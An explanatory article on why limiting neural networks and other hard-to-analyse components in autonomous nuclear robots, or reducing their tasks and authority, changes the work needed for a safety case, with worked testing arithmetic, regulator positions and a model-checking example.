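# Limiting hard-to-analyse components in autonomous systems, and what this saves in a safety case

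## What the principle says and the terms it needs

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without human intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner would qualify if it could put off cleaning because someone was asleep, but a thermostat does not, because it only reacts to the temperature. Many autonomous systems contain components, especially neural networks, whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict. This matters most where a failure could injure someone, since the operator of such a system often has to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. Designers can reduce this difficulty by using fewer of these components, giving them less to do, or giving them less direct control over the system.

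*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places, says that designers of many autonomous systems may be able to limit the number of hard-to-analyse components, and that doing so reduces the mitigation needed to argue that the system is adequately safe. The reduction covers only the mitigation "related to these components". If a designer replaces a neural network with a laser scanner and some hand-written rules, the precautions against the network's errors are no longer needed, but the scanner and the rules need precautions of their own, so whether the total mitigation falls depends on the replacement.

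The authors offer the claim as guidance, without measurements or a cited study. They do cite a study a few lines earlier, where they argue for testing robots in simulation. In that study, a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

Three of the six authors (Matt Luckcuck, Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis) are academics who work on proving software correct. The other three (Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles) came from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator. The paper is mainly for developers. *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, 2022) describes two workshops held with ONR before the paper, in September 2018 and April 2019. Both were open to nuclear operators, their suppliers and academics, and participants in the second worked through case studies from four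 nuclear organisations, including Sellafield and the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Luckcuck takes "white paper" to mean a document meant as a basis for further consultation and discussion. According to the RAIN Hub, the nuclear robotics research programme behind the project, no agreed standard for autonomous systems existed at the time. The RAIN Hub also thought that ONR's part in the drafting would help developers produce evidence in a form the regulator could accept. The claim therefore carries some authority on what persuades a nuclear inspector, but much less on the size of the saving. ONR has since looked at AI with more than twenty people from ten organisations, and the published findings (ONR, 2026) do not represent a formal regulatory position either.

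### Safety cases, hazards and mitigation

Limiting hard-to-analyse components is supposed to make the safety case easier. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for the regulator's inspectors, distinguishes claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator must show to be true with appropriate confidence. The evidence consists of facts, such as test results and calculations, and the argument is the reasoning from those facts to the claim.

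Suppose a wheeled robot inspects drums of nuclear waste in a store. It drives along the aisles, photographs each drum and reports signs of corrosion. A barrier across one end of the store separates the robot from the people who work there.

The claim is that the robot never hits the barrier. The argument runs as follows. A small program tracks the robot's position and cuts the drive as soon as the robot enters a buffer zone in front of the barrier, and the zone is deeper than the distance the robot needs to stop. For a robot that travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a, that distance is

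d = vt + v²/2a.

At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance d is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres. A buffer zone of 1.2 metres leaves a margin of 0.4 metres. The evidence has to cover each number and each step: brake tests on the store's own floor with the robot fully loaded, timings of the reaction, a proof that the program always cuts the drive inside the zone, and measurements showing that the robot's estimate of its position is never wrong by as much as 0.4 metres. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest checking a software barrier in a similar way.

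The argument does not depend on how the robot recognises a drum. The robot still stops however badly the image software performs, so the case for this claim needs no analysis of that software. Stopping the robot this way does not protect anyone who has climbed over the barrier.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a heavy robot moving close to people or a corroded drum going unreported. Luckcuck and colleagues extend the idea to ethical hazards, such as a hidden bias in training data that affects every decision a system makes. A *mitigation* is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or reduces its harm, and that the safety case must justify. The buffer zone is one, and a padded bumper would be another. A *safety function*, such as stopping short of the barrier, is a function the safety case relies on to prevent or limit a particular harm. Nuclear engineers use some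 of these words more narrowly. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls anything that helps to deliver a safety function a "safety measure", and uses "mitigation" mostly to mean limiting the consequences once protection has failed. The 2021 white paper needs the wider sense because it counts logging a fault or alerting an operator as mitigating action.

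The same draft applies similar reasoning to all hazards. Where a design eliminates a hazard instead of controlling it, ONR expects less need for safety systems and less reliance on them. ONR also wants designers to avoid complexity in the remaining safety systems or, failing that, to show that the complex system is reliable. This reasoning carries over only partly to opaque software, because a neural network, unlike a tank of acid, is not hazardous in itself. It becomes a problem for the safety case only when its output can cause a hazard or when a safety function depends on it.

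### What makes a component hard to analyse

A component is *analysable* if engineers can establish its behaviour for all relevant inputs by inspection, proof or exhaustive checking. A component that is too hard to analyse in this way is *opaque*. Opacity can have several causes, which often occur together.

Perhaps the most basic difficulty is the lack of a full specification. An engineer checks a component by comparing what it does with what it should do, but for many perception tasks nobody can write down what the component should do. For example, no one can define in pixel values what separates rust from a shadow or a streak of old paint, so developers supply a few thousand labelled photographs instead.

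The behaviour of a *learned component* then comes from those photographs. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a network, often millions of them, until its answers fit the examples. An engineer can read the program that runs the network and still learn almost nothing about how it will label the next drum, because the label depends on the weights. A research report published by ONR found that the nature of machine-learning algorithms often makes their decisions hard to walk through, and that methods for validating the algorithms were still in development. Some learned components are easier to analyse. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that people can sometimes restate what a system has learned as clear rules and analyse those in the traditional way. A decision tree learned from data, for example, may have only a dozen branches and fit on one sheet of paper.

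A large number of possible inputs also makes a component hard to analyse. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, or about 10^24,082. Most of these are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can say exactly which images a camera could produce, so leaving out the noise does not give a list short enough to check. Testing a sample of images is of limited help, because a classifier can give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person. By contrast, if the robot's brakes work at 0.8 and at 1.0 metres per second, an engineer can be fairly confident that they work at 0.9. Luckcuck and colleagues mention that altering a few pixels might make a classifier label a red traffic light as green, and they want any safety case that includes such a classifier to contain evidence on this point. The number of possible inputs matters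 more here than the technique used. A network that takes two sensor readings with 256 levels each has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

Finally, some systems keep learning in use, so tests made before deployment cover only an earlier version of the component. Luckcuck and colleagues advise developers to avoid learning in use unless it is absolutely necessary.

The inspection robot might contain three kinds of decision-making software, and they fare very differently.

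A rule-based decision program is a set of actions, each with a condition attached. For example, a robot might return to its charger if the battery is low and no inspection is under way. If the program works from ten yes-or-no facts, they have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. A model checker, a tool that tests a property in every state of a formal description, can check them all and show that the program never chooses "drive forward" while "obstacle ahead" is true. Larger programs can have more states than the computer running the checker can handle. The result also covers only how the program chooses actions from the facts it is given. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the program can still choose to drive into it without violating the property.

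A planner works from a model of the world, such as a map and a list of what each action does, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Nobody can read every plan it might produce, but the search procedure is ordinary software, and an engineer can check any single plan against fixed limits before the robot carries it out. The plans are only as correct as the model, so Luckcuck and colleagues want experts in the working environment to help build it, formal techniques to check it for inconsistencies, and the robot to monitor for changes that make it out of date. This work is laborious, but people can read the model they are checking.

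The neural network that classifies photographs has no equivalent of the rule list or the map. Engineers can estimate its worst error rate and how stable its answers are under small changes to the image. This evidence is useful but falls well short of establishing the network's behaviour for all relevant inputs. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) make the same distinction in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* They write that low-level decisions such as image classification may be beyond strong mathematical analysis, but that strong verification is possible for high-level choices about what the system does, and that developers should treat it as essential.

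Designers use opaque components in situations where nobody can plan every response beforehand. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that in many such situations the system is required to be able to behave flexibly in unexpected ways. A designer who limits opaque components may therefore be giving up some of what the system was for.

### Three meanings of "limiting"

The word "limiting" can cover three kinds of restraint. Luckcuck and colleagues' passage on limiting is about restricting the number of components, and they recommend the other two kinds elsewhere in the white paper.

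Taken literally, the principle means using *fewer opaque components*, by removing them or replacing them with analysable ones. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a clear specification, linked to the design, can help show which opaque components a system needs.

*Smaller tasks* means that the opaque component stays but does less. The closest advice in the white paper, which is about autonomy in general, is to start with a remote-controlled robot and hand over a few tasks or decisions at a time, so that developers have less to verify at each step.

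*Less direct authority* means that more stands between the component's output and a physical movement. Arrangements range from output that drives a motor to software that only advises a person, who then acts. Luckcuck and colleagues propose the advisory arrangement as a prototype stage for tasks that matter greatly to safety. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that a joint paper by the Canadian, American and British nuclear regulators covers how to manage AI systems according to the consequences of failure and the level of autonomy, neither of which is a count of components.

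A design can improve on one of these but stay the same or get worse on the others. Suppose the inspection robot has two neural networks. One detects obstacles and starts and stops the motors directly. The other grades corrosion and writes its grades into a report. Merging them into one network halves the number of opaque components. But the merged network has a larger task than either had, it still commands the motors, and retraining it to grade corrosion better might now change how it detects people.

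Alternatively, the engineer could keep both networks but give the obstacle detector a smaller task. Instead of naming each object and predicting its path, it would only report whether anything stands within two metres. The number of networks and their command over the motors would stay the same. Or the engineer could leave both networks alone and fit a laser scanner with a simple speed limiter between the obstacle detector and the wheels. This would reduce the detector's authority and change nothing else about the networks, but the engineer would have to justify the new component in the safety case.

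How much mitigation a design saves also depends on which opaque component is removed, so a count of them is a poor guide. If a person grades the photographs instead of the corrosion network, the count falls from two to one, but the argument about collisions is as hard as before, because that network had no influence on the motors. The safety case no longer needs whatever it contained to guard against the network missing a corroded drum.

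Engineers and researchers disagree about how far to limit opaque components. Some think designers should use opaque techniques only where nothing analysable will do, as Luckcuck and colleagues also advise. Others would keep the opaque component and have a simpler one check it, which Luckcuck and colleagues also recommend, under the names "monitor" and "governor". A third group would argue that the learned component itself is safe, using evidence about its data, training and performance. A fourth would let a single learned system do the whole task, and judge the safety of the system as a whole.

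## How hard-to-analyse components add work to a safety case

The choice between these approaches depends partly on how much work an opaque component adds to a safety case. One example is the inspection robot's obstacle detector, the neural network that starts and stops the motors. If maintenance workers started entering the store while the robot was running, the barrier would no longer keep it away from people.

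### Hazards, claims and evidence

The work begins with a list of hazards. If the detector misses a person, the robot may hit them. If it misses a drum, the robot may knock the drum over and split it. If it reports an obstacle that does not exist, the robot stops, and someone may have to walk into a radioactive store to fetch it.

A faulty laser scanner could cause the same accidents, but with a neural network it is much harder to say when they will happen. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to look for such cases, applied to a robotic glovebox, a sealed box in which robot arms handle radioactive samples. For each decision the system could make, the team compared the real state of the world with the state the system had inferred. For the inspection robot, one mismatch would be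 a worker crouching in the aisle while the detector reports a clear path, so the robot drives on. The glovebox analysis produced so many possible outcomes that the team had to rate them by severity, and they relied on peer review to judge whether the list was complete.

The safety case must then make claims about each serious hazard. In the trials behind ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), regulators and nuclear operators built mock safety cases on three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. For the detector, the requirement might be to report any person or drum within two metres, and to fail dangerously at most once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when something really is in the way.

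A neural network makes all three claims harder to support. The training photographs have to serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designers meant. Evidence that the network meets the requirement is hard to get. If the lamps dim or the workers get new overalls, its performance may change even though nobody has changed the network.

UK nuclear regulation asks for two "legs" of evidence. *Production excellence* means showing that the developers followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system. *Independent confidence-building measures* are checks and tests of the finished system by people who did not build it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study that ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, found problems with both legs.

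Good practice for conventional software works because a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code, and remove faults at each stage. Training a neural network has no equivalent stages, and experts have not agreed on what counts as good practice in training. Independent checking tools can prove that the program running the network will not crash, but not that the network's answers are right. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from testing the network as a black box.

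These tests are laborious because a person usually has to label each test image or check each answer. They can also mislead, because developers often set aside part of their image collection for testing, and if the collection has no photographs of people crouching, the tests won't include any either. Many networks give a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard warns against reading it as the probability that the answer is right.

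### What testing can show

Suppose the detector has an unknown probability p of failing dangerously on any one demand. The chance that it gets through n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

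(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n demands without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand. Meeting a target of one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands at that confidence level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. If staging each demand in the store takes five minutes, the testing takes 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days around the clock.

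The rule assumes that the demands are independent and representative of real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that the network stays the same throughout. For example, 30,000 photographs of one man standing in one aisle would provide little more evidence than one. A detector that just meets the target, with an average of one failure in 10,000 demands, has only a 5% chance of passing the test. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. If it fails once during the tests and the engineers accept the failure without changing anything, they need about 47,000 demands in total instead of 30,000.

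If they retrain the network to fix the fault, they have a new network, so the count goes back to zero. Adelard thinks that almost any change to the training process is likely to require complete revalidation, since even the order of the training examples can alter the result. But ONR thinks that not every change requires complete revalidation, and wants operators to assess the impact of each change in proportion. ONR's view seems easier to defend for a new lamp in the store than for retraining, because except in the simplest networks, nobody can predict how retraining will alter the answers.

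One failure in 10,000 is a modest target. For the most serious failures of civil aircraft systems, the usual target is one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot support such claims. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees software run for t hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, and did not think it could make up the difference. Ricky Butler and George Finelli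 reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They added that running several versions of a program side by side does not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

Both papers are about ordinary software, so this limit applies beyond neural networks. But engineers can often supplement tests of ordinary software with proofs, while they have much less to add to tests of an opaque component.

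### Does the number of components matter?

The same arithmetic can show what a designer saves by having fewer opaque components. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot uses four neural networks to avoid people. They detect obstacles, judge distance, estimate the robot's speed and estimate how slippery the floor is. Assume that a failure of any one is dangerous, and that the target for the whole robot is still one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands.

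If the engineers divide the target equally, each network may fail at most once in 40,000 demands. Each then needs about 120,000 failure-free test demands, so the four need about 480,000 in all. With k networks the total is about 30,000k², because there are k networks to test and each has a target k times stricter than the overall one. Removing one of the four networks would reduce the total to about 270,000, provided that its replacement needs no statistical testing.

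Alternatively, the engineers can test the whole robot. Every demand then exercises all four networks together, so 30,000 demands without a failure are enough, as they were for one network. Removing a network does not reduce the number of tests in this case. It does so only when the engineers argue the safety of each component separately.

If only the total risk matters, the engineers can also test the networks separately but make a single claim about the sum of their failure probabilities. The chance that all four networks pass n tests each is about e^(−n(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)), so 30,000 failure-free tests of each network, 120,000 in all, bound the sum at one in 10,000.

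| Opaque components | Tested separately, each against its own share | Tested separately, one claim about the sum | Tested together as a whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 480,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |

These are total numbers of failure-free demands. In the second column, each component's bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the confidence that all four bounds hold may be only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, if the four sets of tests are independent. Raising it to 95% takes about 175,000 demands per network, or 700,000 in all. An operator might want this if four suppliers each had to guarantee their own product. For the total risk alone, 480,000 demands are more than enough. The four shares can be added even if the networks do not fail independently in use, because the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum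 of their individual chances of failure.

Retraining any one network changes the whole system, which casts doubt on the results of whole-system tests for all 30,000 demands. A robot with four networks will probably need retraining more often than a robot with one. Whole-system tests can also be slow or dangerous to stage, although developers of road vehicles can collect mileage from a fleet.

### Filling the gap

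Suppose the team has one obstacle detector and can test it on 3,000 representative demands. If the detector passes them all, the tests support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. The target is one in 10,000, so mitigations have to supply the remaining factor of ten. Adelard distinguishes three claims that a safety case can make about an AI component's failures, and each adds its own work.

One possible argument is that the detector's failures do no harm. The engineers could limit the robot to a very low speed and pad its front, so that it cannot injure anyone whatever the detector reports. They would then have to show that the speed limiter works and that the force of a collision at full load is too low to cause injury. They would also have to justify using a neural network at all because, as Adelard points out, if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be safe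 too.

Another argument is that something else would prevent the accident. A laser scanner that cuts the motors would close the gap if it missed no more than one in ten of the people the detector missed. The safety case then needs evidence that the scanner detects people, that it acts in time, that cutting the motors leaves the robot in a safe state, and that no single fault disables both scanner and detector. It also needs evidence that the scanner does not stop the robot so often that staff switch the scanner off. A human supervisor could replace the scanner, but would have to stay alert through months without incident and notice the danger in time.

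The remaining claim is that the risk is worth taking because the AI prevents a greater one. UK operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by taking every reasonable measure. If the robot spares workers a radiation dose, that counts in its favour. The operator then has to estimate the risks with and without the robot, and ONR notes that real-world data for such comparisons is often scarce.

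Some mitigations control the conditions in which the network operates. If the developers trained the detector on well-lit photographs, the operator may need to install extra lamps and a sensor that stops the robot when a lamp fails. The lamps and sensor then need maintenance, and the safety case must cover them too.

### What disappears and what moves

If the designers remove the detector and a person drives the robot from a control room, much of this work disappears. Nobody has to justify the training data, run thousands of image tests or repeat them after retraining. But the robot can still hit someone, so the safety case must show that the driver can see the whole aisle, that the video arrives without much delay, and that nobody drives for too long. If the operator instead replaces the robot with workers carrying cameras, the collision hazard disappears too, but the workers receive a radiation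 dose.

If a laser scanner and some hand-written rules replace the detector, the safety case makes the same claims about collisions, but the evidence is easier to get. Engineers can check the rules with a model checker and measure the scanner's range on dark, shiny and narrow objects. But a scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane at ankle height will miss a ladder sticking out from a shelf, and this hazard needs a mitigation that the camera may not have needed.

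Finally, the designers can keep the network but take it out of the safety function. The network would choose the route, and the scanner would stop the robot. The network would no longer need testing on 30,000 demands, because the claim of one failure in 10,000 would depend on the scanner and the motor cut-off. The safety case would need an argument that the network cannot interfere with either of them. It would also still need some evidence of the network's performance, because a robot that often drove towards people would put too many demands on the scanner. The work on brakes, batteries and floor conditions stays much the same in all three designs, except where nobody uses the robot.

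### A safety case for a robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis (2023) worked through a choice of this kind in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*. They built on the 2021 white paper, which Dennis co-wrote, and received comments from ONR and Sellafield. Their safety case is for a hypothetical robot that moves around a pond and surveys it to help with the clean-up. The pond holds spent reactor fuel under more than 10 metres of water. Because the robot does not exist, some of the evidence in the safety case consists of placeholders.

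Possible hazards include splashes from the propellers, a hydrogen explosion at the surface, a breakdown after which the robot cannot be retrieved, and a collision with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis analyse only the collision. They assume that it would cause a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts, which is less than an average person in the UK receives in a year, and say that the same strategies would be suitable for doses up to 20 millisieverts. They also assume that an earlier study of the options has shown that the job needs an autonomous robot. The case therefore does not examine whether a simpler machine would do, and it does not cover hazards that could kill.

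They offer two ways to deal with the collision. *Method 1* surrounds the robot with "cat's whiskers", thin feelers attached to small switches. When a whisker touches something, its switch opens a relay that cuts power to the propellers. The whiskers, switches and relay are separate from the robot's control system, so the argument about stopping does not depend on how the robot navigates. The operator has to prove that this guard works as designed and is reliable enough for the hazard, and both are fairly easy because the guard is so simple. A real safety case would also have to cover how far the robot drifts after the power goes off, since cutting power to the propellers does not brake it.

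Anderson and Dennis still ask for a minimal claim that the guard will not have to act too often. Frequent contact would wear out the parts and tempt the operator to ignore or disable them. In practice this claim has to rest at least partly on the navigation software, so the opaque component still needs scrutiny even under Method 1. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that an operator could use Method 1 now. Its disadvantage is that the robot can only stop, whereas an intelligent robot might steer away.

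*Method 2* makes autonomy part of the safety function. A neural network classifies camera images for navigation, but Anderson and Dennis think no safety claim can currently rest on it. They add an independent ultrasonic or laser sensor, built from conventional hardware and software, and base the safety claim on that sensor. If either the network or the sensor reports an obstacle, a separate rule-based program chooses an evasive action. The network can therefore trigger an evasive action but cannot prevent one that the sensor triggers. Because the network can also raise false alarms, the rules have to keep the robot safe when it avoids an obstacle that is not there.

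This method requires much more proof. Besides showing that the sensor is reliable, the operator must show that the rule-based program complies with standards, has a low enough probability of failure and always chooses an action that avoids the collision. A model checker could establish the last point by running the program's actual code through its possible states. But Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool that could do this and also check how quickly the program responds. They suggested a timer that triggers a default safe action, such as the full stop of Method 1, if the program takes too long. The proof must also extend from the requirements to the finished hardware, and they judged that the tools for this were not ready. Their own verification software was an academic product that depended on Java, which they thought less suitable than a language designed for safety-critical systems.

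Both methods keep the neural network in the robot, but the main safety claim does not depend on it in either. The designers limit the network's authority without reducing the number of opaque components. This supports the paper's view that autonomy does not always require new mitigations, since a remotely controlled pond robot might also need whiskers. Method 2 adds autonomy to the safety function as a set of readable rules, so the case does not show how to justify an opaque component in that function.

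### Effort in practice

Mulvana and colleagues, who include engineers from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, roughly estimated the extra work for a real glovebox with two robot arms. They imagined adding AI that would identify samples and guide them through cutting, cleaning and packaging. They expect a safety case for the AI to take at least as much effort as the conventional one, which would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance in the short term.

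This estimate comes from a project that was about 40% complete and had cut its scope to four tasks, including grasping an object and preparing to cut a sample. The team was also learning a new method and expects later projects to be quicker. The estimate compares a system with AI to one without, so it does not show what a designer would save by using three neural networks instead of four. The glovebox was also a favourable case, because its interior was sealed and the team had few changes in lighting, pressure or humidity to consider.

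The team also found that pre-defined routines could easily replace the autonomous decisions in a significant number of cases. This finding supports the white paper's advice more directly than the time estimate does, since it suggests that designers sometimes add autonomy where the task does not need it. Mulvana and colleagues warn that AI can make an otherwise sound system less safe, and want designers to justify each use of it. But they also warn against settling on the hardware before the hazards are clear, because this could restrict the robot's abilities unnecessarily.

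*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of six regulatory and assurance bodies, including ONR and the Civil Aviation Authority, from a workshop in Manchester in September 2024. It does not say which body held which view. One group considered a wheeled robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material. The group advised limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts of the system and using proven technology to make the robot more reliable. This seems to mean that new kinds of argument should cover as little of the robot as possible. The group also wanted the safety case to consider hardware that compensates for software errors, as the whiskers do in the pond.

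Elsewhere in the workshop, participants asked for tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. Keeping the network out of the safety function requires this extra evidence, which a robot without AI would not need. The group also noted that errors in the AI or in the robot's map could lead to missed inspections. A guard against collisions would not prevent these.

### The UK nuclear regulator's position

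ONR does not require operators to avoid opaque components. UK nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which ONR published, advised that ONR's safety principles were sound, but that the guidance around them would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to AI. On its current web page, *Artificial intelligence*, ONR promises to encourage the use of AI on nuclear sites.

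In May 2026, ONR published its most recent findings, from a seven-month project on using AI to read radiographs of welds and to characterise and sort nuclear waste. Both uses involved networks that do a single task and do not learn in use. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, although whether they meet the requirements will depend on the detailed designs.

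The targets in these projects are very different from one failure in 10,000. The weld network should find 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. Since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05, finding 29 such defects in a row would be enough, about a thousandth of the testing that the obstacle detector needs. The low target is acceptable because inspection is one of several independent layers of protection, and all of them would have to fail before anyone was harmed. However, good welding produces few defects, so developers may struggle to find enough to train and test the network.

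In the waste-sorting project, a network picks out particular items in place of a human operator, and a gamma detector that uses no AI then checks their radioactivity. The network detects about 80% of the items, whereas the existing manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place. The operators want to keep that record while sorting faster. The gamma detector can catch items that the network picks out wrongly, but items that the network misses need some other safeguard.

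ONR is more cautious about more serious hazards. Summarising research it commissioned, it writes that nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences, but that AI can work alongside other technology in many nuclear applications. It now also sees signs that suitable system designs may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some cases. This is close to what Anderson and Dennis proposed, and it supports limiting what an AI component can do more than counting how many there are.

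A companion study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades AI components by the effect of their failures and by how easily other equipment can detect them. A component whose failure would significantly affect a safety function is rated medium risk if conventional monitors can detect the failure and high risk if they cannot. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. The study places the nuclear industry early in the first of three phases, which is mainly about identifying gaps.

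The amount of mitigation may also change over a system's life. ONR suggests that operators who are unsure how reliable an AI component is should start with stricter controls, then remove any that prove unnecessarily onerous once they have experience with the system. They may have to plan for this from the start, because a control built into the structure of a plant can be hard to remove.

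## First view: use opaque techniques only where nothing analysable will do

The simplest way to avoid the extra work is to leave the opaque component out. Luckcuck and colleagues propose as a design principle that developers should favour forms of autonomy that people can understand and verify, and should use opaque statistical techniques only where necessary. Two years earlier, Luckcuck (2019) had gone slightly further in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics*, writing that safety-critical systems should arguably use the most predictable and analysable techniques for any autonomous component.

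The 2021 white paper compares the decision to choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system, where ease of verification is a key factor. Engineers who write braking or flight-control software often use a restricted version of an ordinary language. Some of these versions prohibit programs from requesting more memory while they are running, because the request might fail at a bad moment. This restriction makes programming less convenient but prevents that fault.

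The comparison works less well for perception. With enough effort, a programmer can usually rewrite a program in a stricter language, but perhaps nobody can write rules that recognise rust.

When software takes over a decision from a person, engineers gain a chance to examine that decision. They can check every choice that a short list of rules allows, which they could not do for a crane driver. A designer who replaces the driver with a large neural network mostly ignores this opportunity, which Luckcuck and colleagues think is a waste.

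### Choosing a technique for each function

The choice starts with a written definition of each task. Luckcuck and colleagues say it should cover the inputs, the conditions required before the task starts, the steps, the expected outputs, possible failures and how the system should recover. If a person does the job now, they advise developers to first study how that person does it safely, since the documented procedure may differ from what skilled workers do.

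The designer can then ask whether an analysable technique would meet each definition. For the inspection robot, the answers might be as follows.

A feedback controller can hold a steady speed by measuring the speed many times a second and adjusting the motor power. Its behaviour follows from equations, but Luckcuck and colleagues still want evidence that the equations match the real machine, that any simplifications in the software are valid, and that the controller can cope with changes such as a worn wheel. A planner with a map can choose the route, and a short list of rules can determine when to inspect, recharge or stop.

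If the operator puts a barcode on every drum, the robot can identify each one just by reading its code, a task that engineers can specify exactly. Without barcodes, recognising individual drums seems to need a neural network. Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than analysing software that can handle them as they are.

Grading corrosion is what remains. The network stays for this task, but it only writes grades into a report.

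Luckcuck and colleagues do not define "necessary", and the definition affects which techniques a designer may use. Suppose the robot must find 95% of corroded drums. A simple colour test under fixed lighting finds 96%, and a network finds 99%. If "necessary" means that nothing analysable meets the requirement, the designer must use the colour test and miss four corroded drums in a hundred instead of one. The designer can use the network if "necessary" means that nothing analysable performs as well, but that definition would probably allow a network for most perception tasks.

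### A decision program and its proof

Rules for choosing actions often take the form of a *belief-desire-intention* program. Its beliefs are stored facts from the sensors, its desires are goals, and its intentions are the plans it has started to carry out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as mature and widely adopted, and points out that the beliefs, goals and plans also provide a natural explanation of each choice.

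A small program for the inspection robot might have three beliefs (obstacle ahead, battery low, at the drum) and four plans. Each plan has a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the program can select it.

| Goal | Guard | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the drum | At the drum | Take a photograph |
| Inspect the drum | Not at the drum, no obstacle, battery not low | Turn towards the drum, then drive forward a short way |
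| Recharge | Battery low, no obstacle | Turn towards the charger, then drive forward a short way |
| Either | Obstacle ahead | Stop |

The engineers want to prove that the program never orders "drive forward" while it believes that there is an obstacle ahead. In the notation of temporal logic, where □ means "at every moment", this is

□(drive forward → ¬ believes(obstacle ahead)).

In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs and then performs one action. A model checker starts from the program's initial state and tries all 2³ = 8 combinations of beliefs. Where the guards allow two plans, as when the robot is at the drum with a low battery and a clear path, the checker follows both. It then tries all eight combinations again from every resulting situation.

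In this program, the checker finds a fault within two cycles. The robot starts away from the drum with a charged battery and a clear path, so it selects the second plan and turns. During the turn a worker steps in front of it, and "obstacle ahead" becomes true. But the program checked the guard only when it selected the plan, so the robot drives forward next. The checker prints this sequence, and the engineers change the program so that it rechecks the guard before every action.

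They then run the checker again. The program has at most 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 states, because there are eight combinations of beliefs, three stages (between plans, after turning towards the drum, or after turning towards the charger), and two possibilities for whether it has inspected the drum. Over 1,000 cycles the sensors could supply 8^1,000 sequences of beliefs, but the program's options depend only on its current state. So once the checker has examined all 48 states without finding a violation, the property holds for runs of any length.

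A program that never moved the robot would also satisfy this property, so the engineers might also want to prove that the robot eventually inspects the drum. This is false without further assumptions, because an obstacle might never move. They would need to assume, for example, that obstacles eventually move and that charging works.

The safety property also assumes that the sensors supply correct information, a condition Luckcuck states explicitly when calling decisions the key thing to examine. The proof still allows the robot to drive into an obstacle that its sensors miss. Farrell and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a vision system mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A verified program would brake in response to this error. Beliefs can also be out of date. At 1 metre per second, a robot that acts on a reading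 0.2 seconds old has moved 20 centimetres since that reading.

Engineers can write such assumptions down as a contract between components. The decision program assumes that "obstacle ahead" is true whenever something is within two metres, and the perception component has to guarantee it. Farrell and colleagues illustrate this with a rover whose four components each have their own verification technique. They write that it is still an open question how to combine a proof about one component with test results about another into a single level of confidence.

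The model checker is also software and might miss a violation. Where such a mistake would matter greatly, Luckcuck and colleagues suggest using more than one independently accredited tool and comparing the results.

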